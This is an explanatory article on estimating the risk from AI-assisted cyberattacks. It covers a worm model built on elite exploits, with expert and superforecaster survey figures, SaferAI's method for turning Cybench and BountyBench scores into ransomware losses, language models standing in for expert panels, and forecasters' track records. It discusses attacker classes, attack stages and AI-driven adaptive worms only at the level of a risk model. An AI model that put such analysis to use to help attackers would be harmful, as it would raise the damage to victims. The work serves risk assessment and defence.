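None of the teams estimated the chance of an AI-assisted attack that does at least $1 billion of damage. Sentinel could get close by lowering its damage threshold to $1 billion and asking how likely it is that AI did a substantial part of the work if such an attack happens. At its current threshold of $15 billion, a 14% chance of an attack and an assumed 50% chance that AI did a substantial part of the work would give a 7% chance of an AI-assisted attack.

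Some of the attackers counted in that 7% would have succeeded without AI, so the figure would still not be the risk that AI adds. To estimate the added risk, forecasters have to answer the same question twice, once with AI held at its present level and once with a specified advance, as the Swift Centre did with Cybench and GovAI did in its survey on worms. The estimate then depends on how the question describes the advance. Swift's forecasters saw little danger in a benchmark score of 30%, but they might have seen more if the question had described a model that lets moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits.

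## A worked risk model of worms built with AI help

Halstead and Righetti estimated the danger from worms with AI held at its 2025 level and again after a specified advance in AI, to isolate the risk that AI adds. They built a small mathematical model and, with the Forecasting Research Institute, put the same questions to security experts and superforecasters. They conclude that if AI let many moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits, worms would do billions of dollars of extra damage a year. The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand, so readers can see which assumptions produce that answer.

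### Why the model starts from elite exploits

Many people would release a destructive worm if they could. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle is getting an elite exploit, which needs no click from the victim, gives high privileges and works on more than 10 million systems. Their best evidence is the burst of worms that followed the 2017 leak of the NSA's tools, and they also look at what such exploits cost.

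Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite one. If lone hackers could write them, tens of thousands of people could supply the market and the price would collapse. In 2016 Google offered a first prize of $200,000 for breaking into its Android phones knowing only the phone number and email address, and after six months it had received no viable entries.

Known attacks support the same conclusion. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to sort Google researchers' list of zero-days that attackers had used since 2020. Only nine of the 287 looked like elite exploits, four from 2020 to 2024 and five from 2025. Spyware companies and states were behind most of them, and none is known to have come from an ordinary lone hacker. The sorting was preliminary, and the list can't include exploits that are still secret.

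It is less clear how much harder the exploit is to build than the rest of the worm. The press reported that the NSA spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, but not how many people worked on it. Halstead and Righetti assume teams of one, three and five people, which gives 12 to 60 person-months of work and a cost of $182,000 to $910,000. Similar guesses for WannaCry without the exploit give 3 to 25 person-months. On their middle assumptions, the exploit took 36 person-months and the rest of the worm took 12. If AI supplied the exploit, a lone hacker would still need about a year of skilled work to build the rest.

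A complex worm called EternalRocks appeared only a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA's tools, compared with WannaCry's two. It had no destructive payload, and whoever made it withdrew it when the press noticed. Nobody knows how many people built it or how skilled they were, so it doesn't show that an amateur could have built it.

### The condition called Elite Exploit Uplift

The model uses the result of an imaginary study to define the advance in AI it assumes. In this scenario, called "Elite Exploit Uplift", researchers find at the end of 2025 that frontier AI enables 25% of TA2 actors (individual professional hackers) to find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits in three months of full-time effort. The median respondents expected AI to reach this level in about 2030 or later.

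This kind of condition is more useful than a benchmark score because it describes what people can do with AI's help. It is also hard to meet, because the same hackers have almost no chance of writing an elite exploit without AI. Halstead and Righetti assume by default the model is open-weight and has no safeguards.

The condition covers only the exploit. It doesn't specify whether AI also helps with the rest of the worm, which changes the result severalfold.

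### The formula

The model needs three numbers for each of the five threat-actor levels, from hobbyists (TA1) to the most capable states (TA5).

- Capability is the probability that an actor picked at random from the class could launch a data-damaging worm within a year if it wanted to.
- Willingness is the probability that at least one actor in the class would launch one within the year if it could.
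- Damage is the economic cost of the attack. It has the same range for every class.

The chance of an attack from class i is its capability multiplied by its willingness:

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

The chance of at least one attack from any class is:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together". Each (1 − pᵢ) is the chance that a class does not attack, so their product is the chance that none of them does. Adding the five probabilities would count years in which two classes attack twice. If two classes each had a 50% chance of attacking, adding would give 100%, but the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. The formula assumes the classes are independent, meaning that an attack by one doesn't change the chance of an attack by another.

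Expected damage is P multiplied by the damage. The model then repeats the calculation with the capabilities each class would have under Elite Exploit Uplift and subtracts the baseline to get the marginal damage, the part due to AI.

The model stops at the first major attack of the year. That attack might frighten companies into better security or inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti found these effects too hard to model. They also kept the number of parameters low, because each extra one requires another choice that readers can't easily check.

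### The baseline for the five classes

To count as capable, an actor must be able to both develop an elite exploit and build a working worm around it. The table uses Halstead and Righetti's own central estimates for a year without further AI progress.

| Class | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest, given the exploit | Willingness | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, hobbyists | 0% | 1% | 99% | About 0% |
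| TA2, individual professionals | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| TA3, criminal groups and similar | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| TA4, states such as North Korea | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| TA5, the most capable states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

For TA4, the calculation is 0.33 × 1.00 × 0.04 = 0.0132, or 1.3%. Putting all five classes into the formula gives:

P = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.00007) × (1 − 0.0008) × (1 − 0.0132) × (1 − 0.0285) = 0.042

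In this model, the chance of a major worm in a given year is about 4%. Nearly all of that risk comes from states, the actors most able to attack, even though they rarely want to, because the people most willing to attack don't have the ability.

The willingness figures for states are based on very little history. For TA5, NotPetya is one case in 26 years, or about 4% a year. Halstead and Righetti also multiplied the yearly chance of war between leading states (0.4% to 4%) by the chance that one of them would use a worm in it (20% to 50%), which gives roughly 0.1% to 2% a year. For TA4, they assume North Korea could have released a major worm between 1998 and 2009, when even amateurs could. It did not, which suggests a yearly chance of no more than about 8%.

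The baseline's 4% chance is about a third of the historical rate, which Halstead and Righetti put at about 13% a year. That rate comes from the two worms that have done at least $1 billion of damage since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya. One reason for the gap is that the exploit column counts only actors who develop their own exploit, and both worms used stolen ones.

The model uses a damage range of $1 billion to $150 billion, based on the 2017 worms and an insurance scenario. The geometric mean of the endpoints is about $12 billion (the square root of 1 × 150). Baseline expected damage is 0.042 × $12 billion, or about $0.5 billion a year.

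Halstead and Righetti's published results come from a simulation run many times. Each run draws a value for every parameter from its range of uncertainty and applies the formula. For every group of estimators, the top of the results' 90% interval is ten to a hundred times the bottom.

The $12 billion figure is suitable for comparison with those medians, but the average would be higher because rare, very costly attacks pull it up. If the damage range is a 90% interval on a lognormal curve (a bell curve when plotted on a scale where equal steps are equal multiples), the average is about $39 billion. Elsewhere Halstead and Righetti give the lower bound as $10 billion instead of $1 billion, which would also move the middle of the range to about $39 billion. Either change would triple every dollar figure in this example.

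### How the survey worked

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people by email and paid them about $700 each on average. The experts knew about security and how AI affects it, but they were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. Some had also commented on drafts of the research.

Small differences in wording can change a forecast a lot, so a few experts and superforecasters first answered draft questions. The team checked how they had understood each question, then rewrote it and tested it again, for two rounds in total.

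| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | July and August 2025 | December 2025 and January 2026 |
| Superforecasters | 13 | 13 |
| Experts | 8, two of whom answered a shorter version | 4 |
| Capability and willingness | Over three months | Over twelve months |
| Total risk and release policies | Yes | No |

The second wave matched the yearly risk that the model is meant to estimate. It also let people change their minds after Anthropic's report on the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign.

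Respondents received a 16-page summary of the research that left out the team's own probabilities and reasoning, to avoid anchoring (the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen). As a result, when a respondent disagreed with the team, nobody could tell whether they had rejected the team's argument or never thought of it. Halstead and Righetti now think that showing respondents everything would have been better. Respondents also had no chance to discuss their answers with each other, though discussion might have exposed misreadings.

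With only four experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so replacing one expert could change it substantially. The superforecasters' medians depend less on any one person, though 13 people is still a small group.

### Where the respondents disagreed

The median expert and the median superforecaster agreed with Halstead and Righetti that at least one hobbyist or lone professional would very probably release a worm if able to. The medians for gangs and states differed widely. Individual answers varied even more, from near 0% to over 60% for every class.

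| Class | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| TA2 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| TA3 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| TA4 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| TA5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The widest gap is over TA3, which includes criminal gangs. Halstead and Righetti point out that some gangs could very probably have released a widely destructive worm between 1998 and 2008, but none did. The Ukrainian gang behind the Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million machines but hardly used them, because the worm had attracted so much attention. Russia, which seldom prosecutes its hackers, arrested members of the DarkSide gang after its attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. A superforecaster could answer that the class contains 100 to 1,000 groups, some of them terrorists, and that only one of them would have to release such a worm.

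The experts' figures for the leading states are hard to reconcile with the record. Their medians for TA5 imply a 32% chance of a worm each year (0.94 × 0.98 × 0.35). There was one such attack from 2009 through 2025, but at that rate the chance of seeing one or none would have been only about 1%. An expert could defend the estimate with evidence that states have become much more willing to do this kind of damage.

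The groups agreed more closely about capability, but this is weaker support than it seems because Halstead and Righetti moved their own estimates towards the survey's wherever they were unsure, including the figures for TA3 and TA4 on exploits and for TA1 to TA3 on the rest of the worm. Experts within each group also disagreed more than the medians show. Some gave TA4 states a 1% to 5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while others gave them more than 50%.

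With each group's median estimates, the formula gives a yearly chance of a major worm of about 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. Most of the risk in the experts' estimate comes from TA5, while most of the risk in the superforecasters' comes from TA3 and TA4. This difference matters for policy because a measure that stops criminal gangs from using an AI model may do nothing about a state that can write its own exploits.

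### What AI adds in the model

To see how the exploit bottleneck works, suppose every class could get an elite exploit, so that every entry in the exploit column of the baseline table became 100%, and nothing else changed. This is more generous than Elite Exploit Uplift because everybody gets an exploit, but stricter because AI gives no help with the rest of the worm.

| | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
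|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a major worm, baseline | 4% | 38% | 26% |
| Yearly chance if every class has an elite exploit | 15% | 56% | 60% |
| Added expected damage, at $12 billion per worm | $1.3 billion | $2.2 billion | $4.1 billion |

Halstead and Righetti's own simulation, which uses estimates of each class's capabilities under Elite Exploit Uplift, gives an added damage of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The simpler experiment's results all fall in that range.

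By Halstead and Righetti's estimates, lone professionals are the largest source of the increase, though their 8% chance of finishing the worm limits how much they add. If AI also raised that 8% to 50%, the yearly chance of a major worm would be about 48% instead of 15%, and the added damage would be over $5 billion. Help with the rest of the worm therefore raises the total more than help with the exploit alone. Halstead and Righetti think an AI that could write elite exploits would probably be good at writing worms too, since both depend on general coding ability. If so, the higher figure is more realistic.

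### What respondents said when asked directly

As a check on the model's structure, people in the first wave also estimated the total risk directly, without breaking it into capability and willingness. The baseline probabilities in the table follow from the increases Halstead and Righetti report, which are 3.5-fold for the median expert and threefold for the median superforecaster.

| Forecast for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With Elite Exploit Uplift |
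|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, median expert | About 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, median superforecaster | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The 41% and 15% forecasts apply only if AI has reached Elite Exploit Uplift and anyone can download the model, so they are not predictions for 2026 as it turned out.

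Respondents attributed the increase mainly to lone professionals being numerous and less restrained than leading states. They also thought less skilled attackers were more likely to cause enormous damage by accident, through poor targeting. Some added that AI this capable would probably strengthen gangs and states as well.

The first explanation fits badly with the experts' later answers. In the second wave, the median expert put a lone professional's chance of finishing a worm at 0% after rounding, even with an elite exploit. If so, exploits alone would add almost nothing to the risk from this group. The two waves had different numbers of experts, and those in the first may have assumed that AI would help with the whole job. Either way, the 41% is poor evidence that lone hackers lack only an exploit.

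In the direct answers, expected damage rises about 4.5-fold for the median expert and 3.3-fold for the median superforecaster, close to the increases in the chance of a $10 billion worm. But the added damage is $52 billion and $23 billion, respectively, well above the model's range of $1 billion to $10 billion.

### Why the surveyed damages look too high

Halstead and Righetti find the respondents' baseline damages implausible. The average since 2009 is on the order of $1 billion a year, but the median respondents expected $10 billion to $15 billion before any further progress in AI. Smaller worms can't make up the difference, because a few very large attacks account for most worm damage.

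The survey's method probably explains part of the gap. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges of total damage, up to $10 trillion. The team multiplied each probability by the damage in its range, added the results and let respondents adjust the total. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Using the geometric midpoint of that range, about $3.2 trillion, this adds roughly $3 billion a year, or nearly a third of the superforecasters' $10 billion. Seeing the range on the form may have encouraged people to assign it some probability.

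A second calculation based on the same groups' forecasts gives much lower damages. Halstead and Righetti combined the forecasts for a $10 billion worm with an assumed cost of $10 billion to $100 billion, which gave baseline damages of $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $990 million for the superforecasters. These figures cover only the first attack of the year and exclude anything far above $100 billion, so they should be lower than the totals for all worms. But the totals are six to ten times as large, which is still hard to explain unless the forecasters expected many large worms a year or a real chance of a trillion-dollar one.

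The historical record alone can't show whether the respondents' figures are too high, because a worm rare and costly enough to justify them would probably not have appeared yet. The limit on how much damage a worm can do is a stronger objection. If no worm can do more than about $150 billion of damage, expected losses of $15 billion a year would require the equivalent of a worst-case worm every ten years, before any further improvement in AI. Someone who rejects that limit has much less reason to dismiss the figures.

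### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is the number of actors. Suppose 100 of 50,000 professional hackers would release a worm if they could, and each hacker, with AI's help, has a 25% chance of writing the exploit and an 8% chance of managing the rest, or 2% overall. If the hackers' outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The model treats the 2% as the chance that the whole class is capable, because Halstead and Righetti assume that all actors in a class have equal ability. Multiplying it by a willingness near 100% gives a chance of success of about 2%.

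Halstead and Righetti acknowledge in a footnote that a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been better. The problem is worst under Elite Exploit Uplift, which is defined by the share of hackers who succeed. A quarter of the 10,000 to 100,000 professionals in TA2 is 2,500 to 25,000 people. Real hackers would use the same AI model against the same software, so their successes would not be fully independent, and the true figure should lie between 2% and 87%. This wide range suggests the model understates the danger from lone hackers.

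The formula also assumes AI doesn't help defenders, which pushes the estimate up. Halstead and Righetti expect a powerful new model to raise the risk for two weeks to three months after its release, while users are still installing patches. They think software makers could start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as versions checked with AI replace older ones. A yearly figure therefore combines a riskier period with a later one that might be safer than before the release. Even a technology that helps attackers more than defenders can reduce the number of attacks if the attackers it helps most don't want to release a worm.

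The model uses the same range of damage per worm with and without the AI advance, although Halstead and Righetti give reasons why AI could make each worm worse. It could remove coding errors like the one that stopped WannaCry, supply zero-days, for which no patch exists, and give people who want to hurt everyone access to worms. If the typical cost of a worm doubled under Elite Exploit Uplift, expected damage in that scenario would double, and the marginal damage would more than double because the baseline would stay the same.

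Some worms might not need an elite exploit. They could combine several weaker exploits, spread when people visit a popular website, or rewrite their own attack as they spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a laboratory prototype of this last kind, in which AI generates the attack while the worm is running. The researchers withheld some operational details to limit misuse. Halstead and Righetti model only worms that can't change their code in this way after release, and accept that other kinds might become dangerous at a lower level of AI capability. An AI company that tested its models only for elite exploits could fail to notice when they reached that level.

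The model does not include the use of elite exploits for espionage or for building botnets. It also leaves out non-economic harm.

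## Turning AI test scores into expected losses

Halstead and Righetti's worm model depends on the result of a study that nobody has run. The research group SaferAI instead starts from tests already run on AI models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps for turning an AI model's test score into an estimate of yearly losses.

Most leading AI companies' safety policies set limits on what a model can do. Companies with such policies never estimate the harm a model could cause, so they can't tell how much harm their safeguards prevent. Murray and colleagues want developers and regulators to be able to set limits on the risk itself, as US aviation rules do by requiring that any failure that would bring down an airliner happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

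### The six steps

1. Define the scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The cyber categories allow 560 combinations, so the team keeps a few that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI.
2. Split each scenario into measurable factors. There are four, compared with three in the worm model: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.
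3. Set a baseline by estimating every factor for attackers without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. The team uses benchmarks because studies of people working with AI cost more and go out of date with the model they tested.
5. Map the scores to the factors. Experts look at benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they estimate what every factor would be if attackers had an AI that could reliably do that task but nothing harder.
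6. Combine the factors by simulation, as in the worm model, to get a range of possible losses.

The baseline depends on reviewers noticing bad numbers. To test whether they do, the team secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

### Nine kinds of attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models with this method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They grade attackers on the RAND scale that the threat-actor levels are based on.

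| Attack | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect invoice payments | TA1 | Small firms, regional banks |
| Data theft with bought passwords | TA2 | Clinics, schools, law firms |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | TA2 | Small and medium firms |
| Flooding a service with traffic, sometimes for ransom | TA3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms |
| Ransomware | TA3 | Small and medium firms |
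| Ransomware | TA3 | Large firms |
| Sabotage of the power supply | TA4 | Regional electricity company |
| Sabotage of the power supply | TA4 | Major electricity company |
| Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | TA5 | Weapons and aerospace maker |

None of the nine attacks involves a worm, and only the one on a major electricity company is meant to cause billions of dollars of damage at once.

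Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success using the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as gaining access and raising privileges. For each attack, they keep only the tactics whose failure would stop it, and they assume that all of these must succeed.

### Ransomware against small firms, without AI

In the fifth model, a gang of about ten people uses ransomware supplied by a larger criminal group to attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang breaks in through a flaw in a system exposed to the internet, then steals and encrypts the companies' data.

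Nobody has counted these gangs, so Murray and colleagues estimate their number from a larger group. They estimate that about 700 affiliates work with the main ransomware suppliers and that 200 of these are ten-person gangs. They assume that 40% of the gangs attack firms of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29, or about 9, which they round to 10. Their 90% range is 1 to 40.

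The figure of 200 attempts a year per gang combines three estimates: 150 based on the gang's working hours, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep the members motivated. The estimate based on working hours gets the most weight.

Preparation always succeeds in this model, which leaves nine tactics that can fail. Multiplying their probabilities gives the chance that an attempt succeeds:

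0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000 per attack. The total is roughly $0.8 million, so the yearly loss is:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

To check the baseline, the team scaled up the gangs' ransom income to cover all affiliates and got about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024, so the baseline is at least the right order of magnitude.

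### From a test score to a change in losses

The team uses two benchmarks. Cybench contains about 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench contains about 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. The team uses BountyBench to inform its estimates for breaking in, running code, raising privileges, and the numbers of gangs and attempts, and Cybench to inform the rest.

The first step is to convert a score into a single "hardest task" that the AI system can solve. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which the team ranks 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, with 1st the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The procedure then counts up from the easiest task for as long as the sum of the ranks stays within 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the system counts as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, and the 14th becomes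 its "hardest task". It had solved only two of those 14, and the 14th was not one of them. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect.

The table shows the most likely value of each factor. The last three rows of the two AI columns combine the published values in the same way as the baseline.

| Factor | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
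| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Raising privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other tactics combined | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
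| Yearly loss by simple multiplication | $102 million | About $260 million | About $600 million |

No single factor changes much, but the small increases multiply.

Murray and colleagues warn against combining most likely values like this, because many of the estimates have a long tail of high values. Their results come from 100,000 simulated draws. With the AI of late 2025, the most likely total is $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves the hardest tasks, it is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. Neither figure can be compared with the $102 million baseline, because that was calculated by simple multiplication.

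As in the worm model, rare and costly outcomes raise the expected losses, to about $450 million with late-2025 AI and $780 million with the stronger AI if the totals follow a lognormal curve. Losses roughly double between the two levels of AI whichever method is used, but the dollar figures differ about fourfold between methods.

### Rounds of experts, and language models in their place

Estimates like these usually come from the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts first answer alone and explain their reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. This repeats until the answers settle. The method is slow and expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites an estimate of three to four months for a three-round study. One risk assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several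 years.

Murray and colleagues used a shorter version, with two rounds of private estimates separated by an online discussion led by superforecasters. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The small-firm ransomware model alone required 50 such estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability.

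The experts' discussion revealed disagreements that a single number would not show. Some thought AI would attract few new gangs because the hardest part is getting accepted by a ransomware supplier. One supplier, LockBit, had required a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could do without a supplier by using old, freely available ransomware code. The experts also made mistakes. For example, one gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing what the baseline was.

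Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only this one model. For all nine, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates while playing five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. The AI columns in the table show these estimates. The team prompted it to work out what each benchmark task requires, give an estimate and then check whether it was too confident. A second round barely changed the answers, so the team used only one. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

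On the ransomware model, the stand-ins' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. They agreed much less on the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage, where the stand-ins' estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if three of these quantities were each 70% lower, the estimated loss would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the human figure. The human experts did expect much larger increases in the total loss than the stand-ins, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

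The stand-ins also sometimes estimated less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, which can't be right because the instructions stated that it could solve all the easier ones too. Their answers varied less than the human experts' did, perhaps because one model was simulating all five people.

### Testing the stand-ins

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models belong on such panels. They automated the whole Delphi process, using models to play the five experts and the facilitator. Fritz also co-wrote the nine-model study with many others, so this is not a fully independent check.

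Nobody can observe the true chance that a gang breaks into a typical firm, so researchers tested the panels on a similar question with a known answer. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. Across the Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym benchmarks, panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for simply predicting the average of the other scores. But the panellists' plausible ranges were often too narrow, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

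Lorenz and Fritz also withheld information to see whether the estimates depended on it. The correlation between predicted and true scores on Cybench was −0.22 with all names hidden and 0.97 with full information. Most of the improvement came from revealing which AI systems had taken the test. The panels therefore used the evidence, but mainly to judge how good each AI system was, and that skill may not help them estimate how many criminals will take up ransomware.

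Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts: an earlier one on malware, the small-firm ransomware study, and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The language models agreed with the human panels on most quantities. They differed most on distant forecasts and on open-ended counts, the kind of quantity that also caused trouble in the ransomware model. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasons and traced one persistent gap in the ransomware study to an ambiguous question. When they clarified it and ran the panel again, the estimates became consistent. Doing this with nine busy specialists would have been slow and expensive.

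These results make it reasonable to use language models to estimate probabilities when good evidence is available. They give much less support for using the models to estimate the number of attackers, which can change the total loss as much as the probabilities can.

### Results across the nine attacks

In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raises the expected loss. The increase is largest for phishing by amateurs, because the stand-ins expected AI to help with researching victims and writing personalised emails. Expected losses are even higher with AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks.

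The expected loss falls in the other two models, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state. The stand-ins reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is at least possible. But part of the fall probably comes from an error in the method. Suppose the number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40. The team's formula gives an average of (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. If a stand-in keeps 10 as its best guess but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10, and the estimated risk drops by about a quarter.

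No single factor explains the results, and AI does not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. The number of attempts is never the largest source of change, partly because the stand-ins expected busier gangs to attract police attention. Among the attack tactics, AI helps most with breaking in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. There is no clear sign that AI lets ransomware gangs start attacking larger firms.

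For the attack on a major electricity company, the stand-ins thought late-2025 AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that AI able to solve the benchmarks probably could. Models' skill with such exploits improved sharply in the spring of 2026.

As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, the method is less suited to attackers who are new to a kind of crime. If no hobbyists attack uranium plants today, the baseline is zero, and no multiplier can raise it. Their results therefore can't settle the main question in Halstead and Righetti's model, which is what happens when people who could never write an elite exploit suddenly can.

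### Objections and replies

A benchmark is no longer useful for estimating losses once the best models solve nearly all of it, because the method can't distinguish a model that barely manages the hardest task from one that is far better. Murray and colleagues therefore chose benchmarks that were still difficult. In late 2025 the best scores they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Scores can rise quickly, though, as GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench showed. The team can switch to a harder benchmark, but somebody then has to redo all the estimates. That takes human experts up to a month of part-time work for each model, which is a large part of the appeal of stand-ins.

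Some benchmarks also have little to do with the factor they are used to estimate. The team uses Cybench's cryptography exercises to estimate how often victims pay a ransom, but admits that neither benchmark is suited to that estimate. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, yet the largest increase with late-2025 AI is in phishing.

Errors that share a cause are harder to deal with. If five probabilities are each 10% too low for unrelated reasons, other errors may cancel them out. If they are all too low because testers didn't bring out an AI model's full abilities, the chance of success is 41% too low (1 − 0.9⁵), and the same mistake affects all nine attacks. Murray and colleagues agree that this could outweigh every other uncertainty. The simulation partly allows for shared errors by taking all the values in each draw from one estimator, so someone who is pessimistic about one factor remains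 so about the others. But it doesn't link an attack's success rate to the number of criminals who attempt it, though more will probably try when it succeeds more often.

The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI and that defenders do nothing new, both of which make the estimated losses too high. But the experts estimate average damage, which reflects rare catastrophes poorly and can make the estimated losses too low. The team recommends modelling such extremes separately.

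A figure like $196 million looks far more exact than the guesses behind it. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn readers not to base decisions directly on them without further validation. They consider comparisons more useful, such as for choosing which stage of an attack to defend first. Even those comparisons need checking, because the current estimates come mostly from stand-ins.

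They publish the numbers so that critics can see exactly where they disagree. It is easier to show that a forecast of a tenfold rise in losses is wrong than a forecast that losses will rise "significantly". Murray and colleagues offer one prediction that outsiders could test. Once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang of this kind should make substantially more attacks, enough for security companies to notice. The stand-ins' most likely figure rises only from 215 to 250 attempts a year, which would be easy to miss, so a clear jump would support the human experts' higher estimates.

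## How far the estimates can be trusted

No attack has yet clearly tested the forecasts of a very large AI-assisted cyberattack. The next best evidence is forecasters' record on related questions about AI and security. They predicted AI test scores fairly well, though their worst error was underestimating scores on hacking. There is much less evidence about how well they predict harm.

### How forecasters did on 2025

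In an AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast how AI would progress during 2025. Most found the survey through posts on X or a newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, which reviewed the results with the organisers, found that the median forecast was close to the actual result on most benchmarks. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%.

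The forecasters' largest benchmark error was on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that SaferAI and the Swift Centre also used. The best score was 35% when they made their forecasts. They expected it to reach 62% by the end of the year, but it reached 82%. Some had ignored the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

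The survey covered cyberattacks only indirectly, through OpenAI's ratings of its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cyber risk level from low to medium, and it did. It also raised its levels for biological and similar weapons (forecast at 30%) and for model autonomy (65%). If the three increases were independent, the forecasts implied about a 12% chance of all three (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65). That suggests the forecasts were too low, but three questions about one company are weak evidence, and general progress in AI probably drove all three increases.

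Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 70% of these ranges on Cybench, but only 58% on AI companies' revenue, which grew almost fivefold. Forecasters were overconfident on these two questions and slightly underconfident on some others.

When the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about an AI-enabled state attack on infrastructure closed, its forecasters collectively put the chance at 4%, and no qualifying attack happened. This is only slight evidence that their estimate was accurate, because a forecast of 1% or 15% would have fit the outcome about as well.

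Forecasting skill may matter more than subject knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a randomised trial that tested whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity and virology. If the same is true of cybersecurity, the lack of a known security specialist on Sentinel's team is less worrying. But Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much AI would help people.

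### Dates that AI progress overtook

The worm survey is the clearest sign of slow updating. In its first wave, in July and August 2025, the median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2032 and the median superforecaster in 2030. Halstead and Righetti give 2031 and 2029 in their summary without saying which wave they mean. They say the second wave covered only capability and willingness, so the source of the earlier dates is unclear. They now say both groups' forecasts "appear conservative", because Claude Mythos Preview arrived within a year of the first wave.

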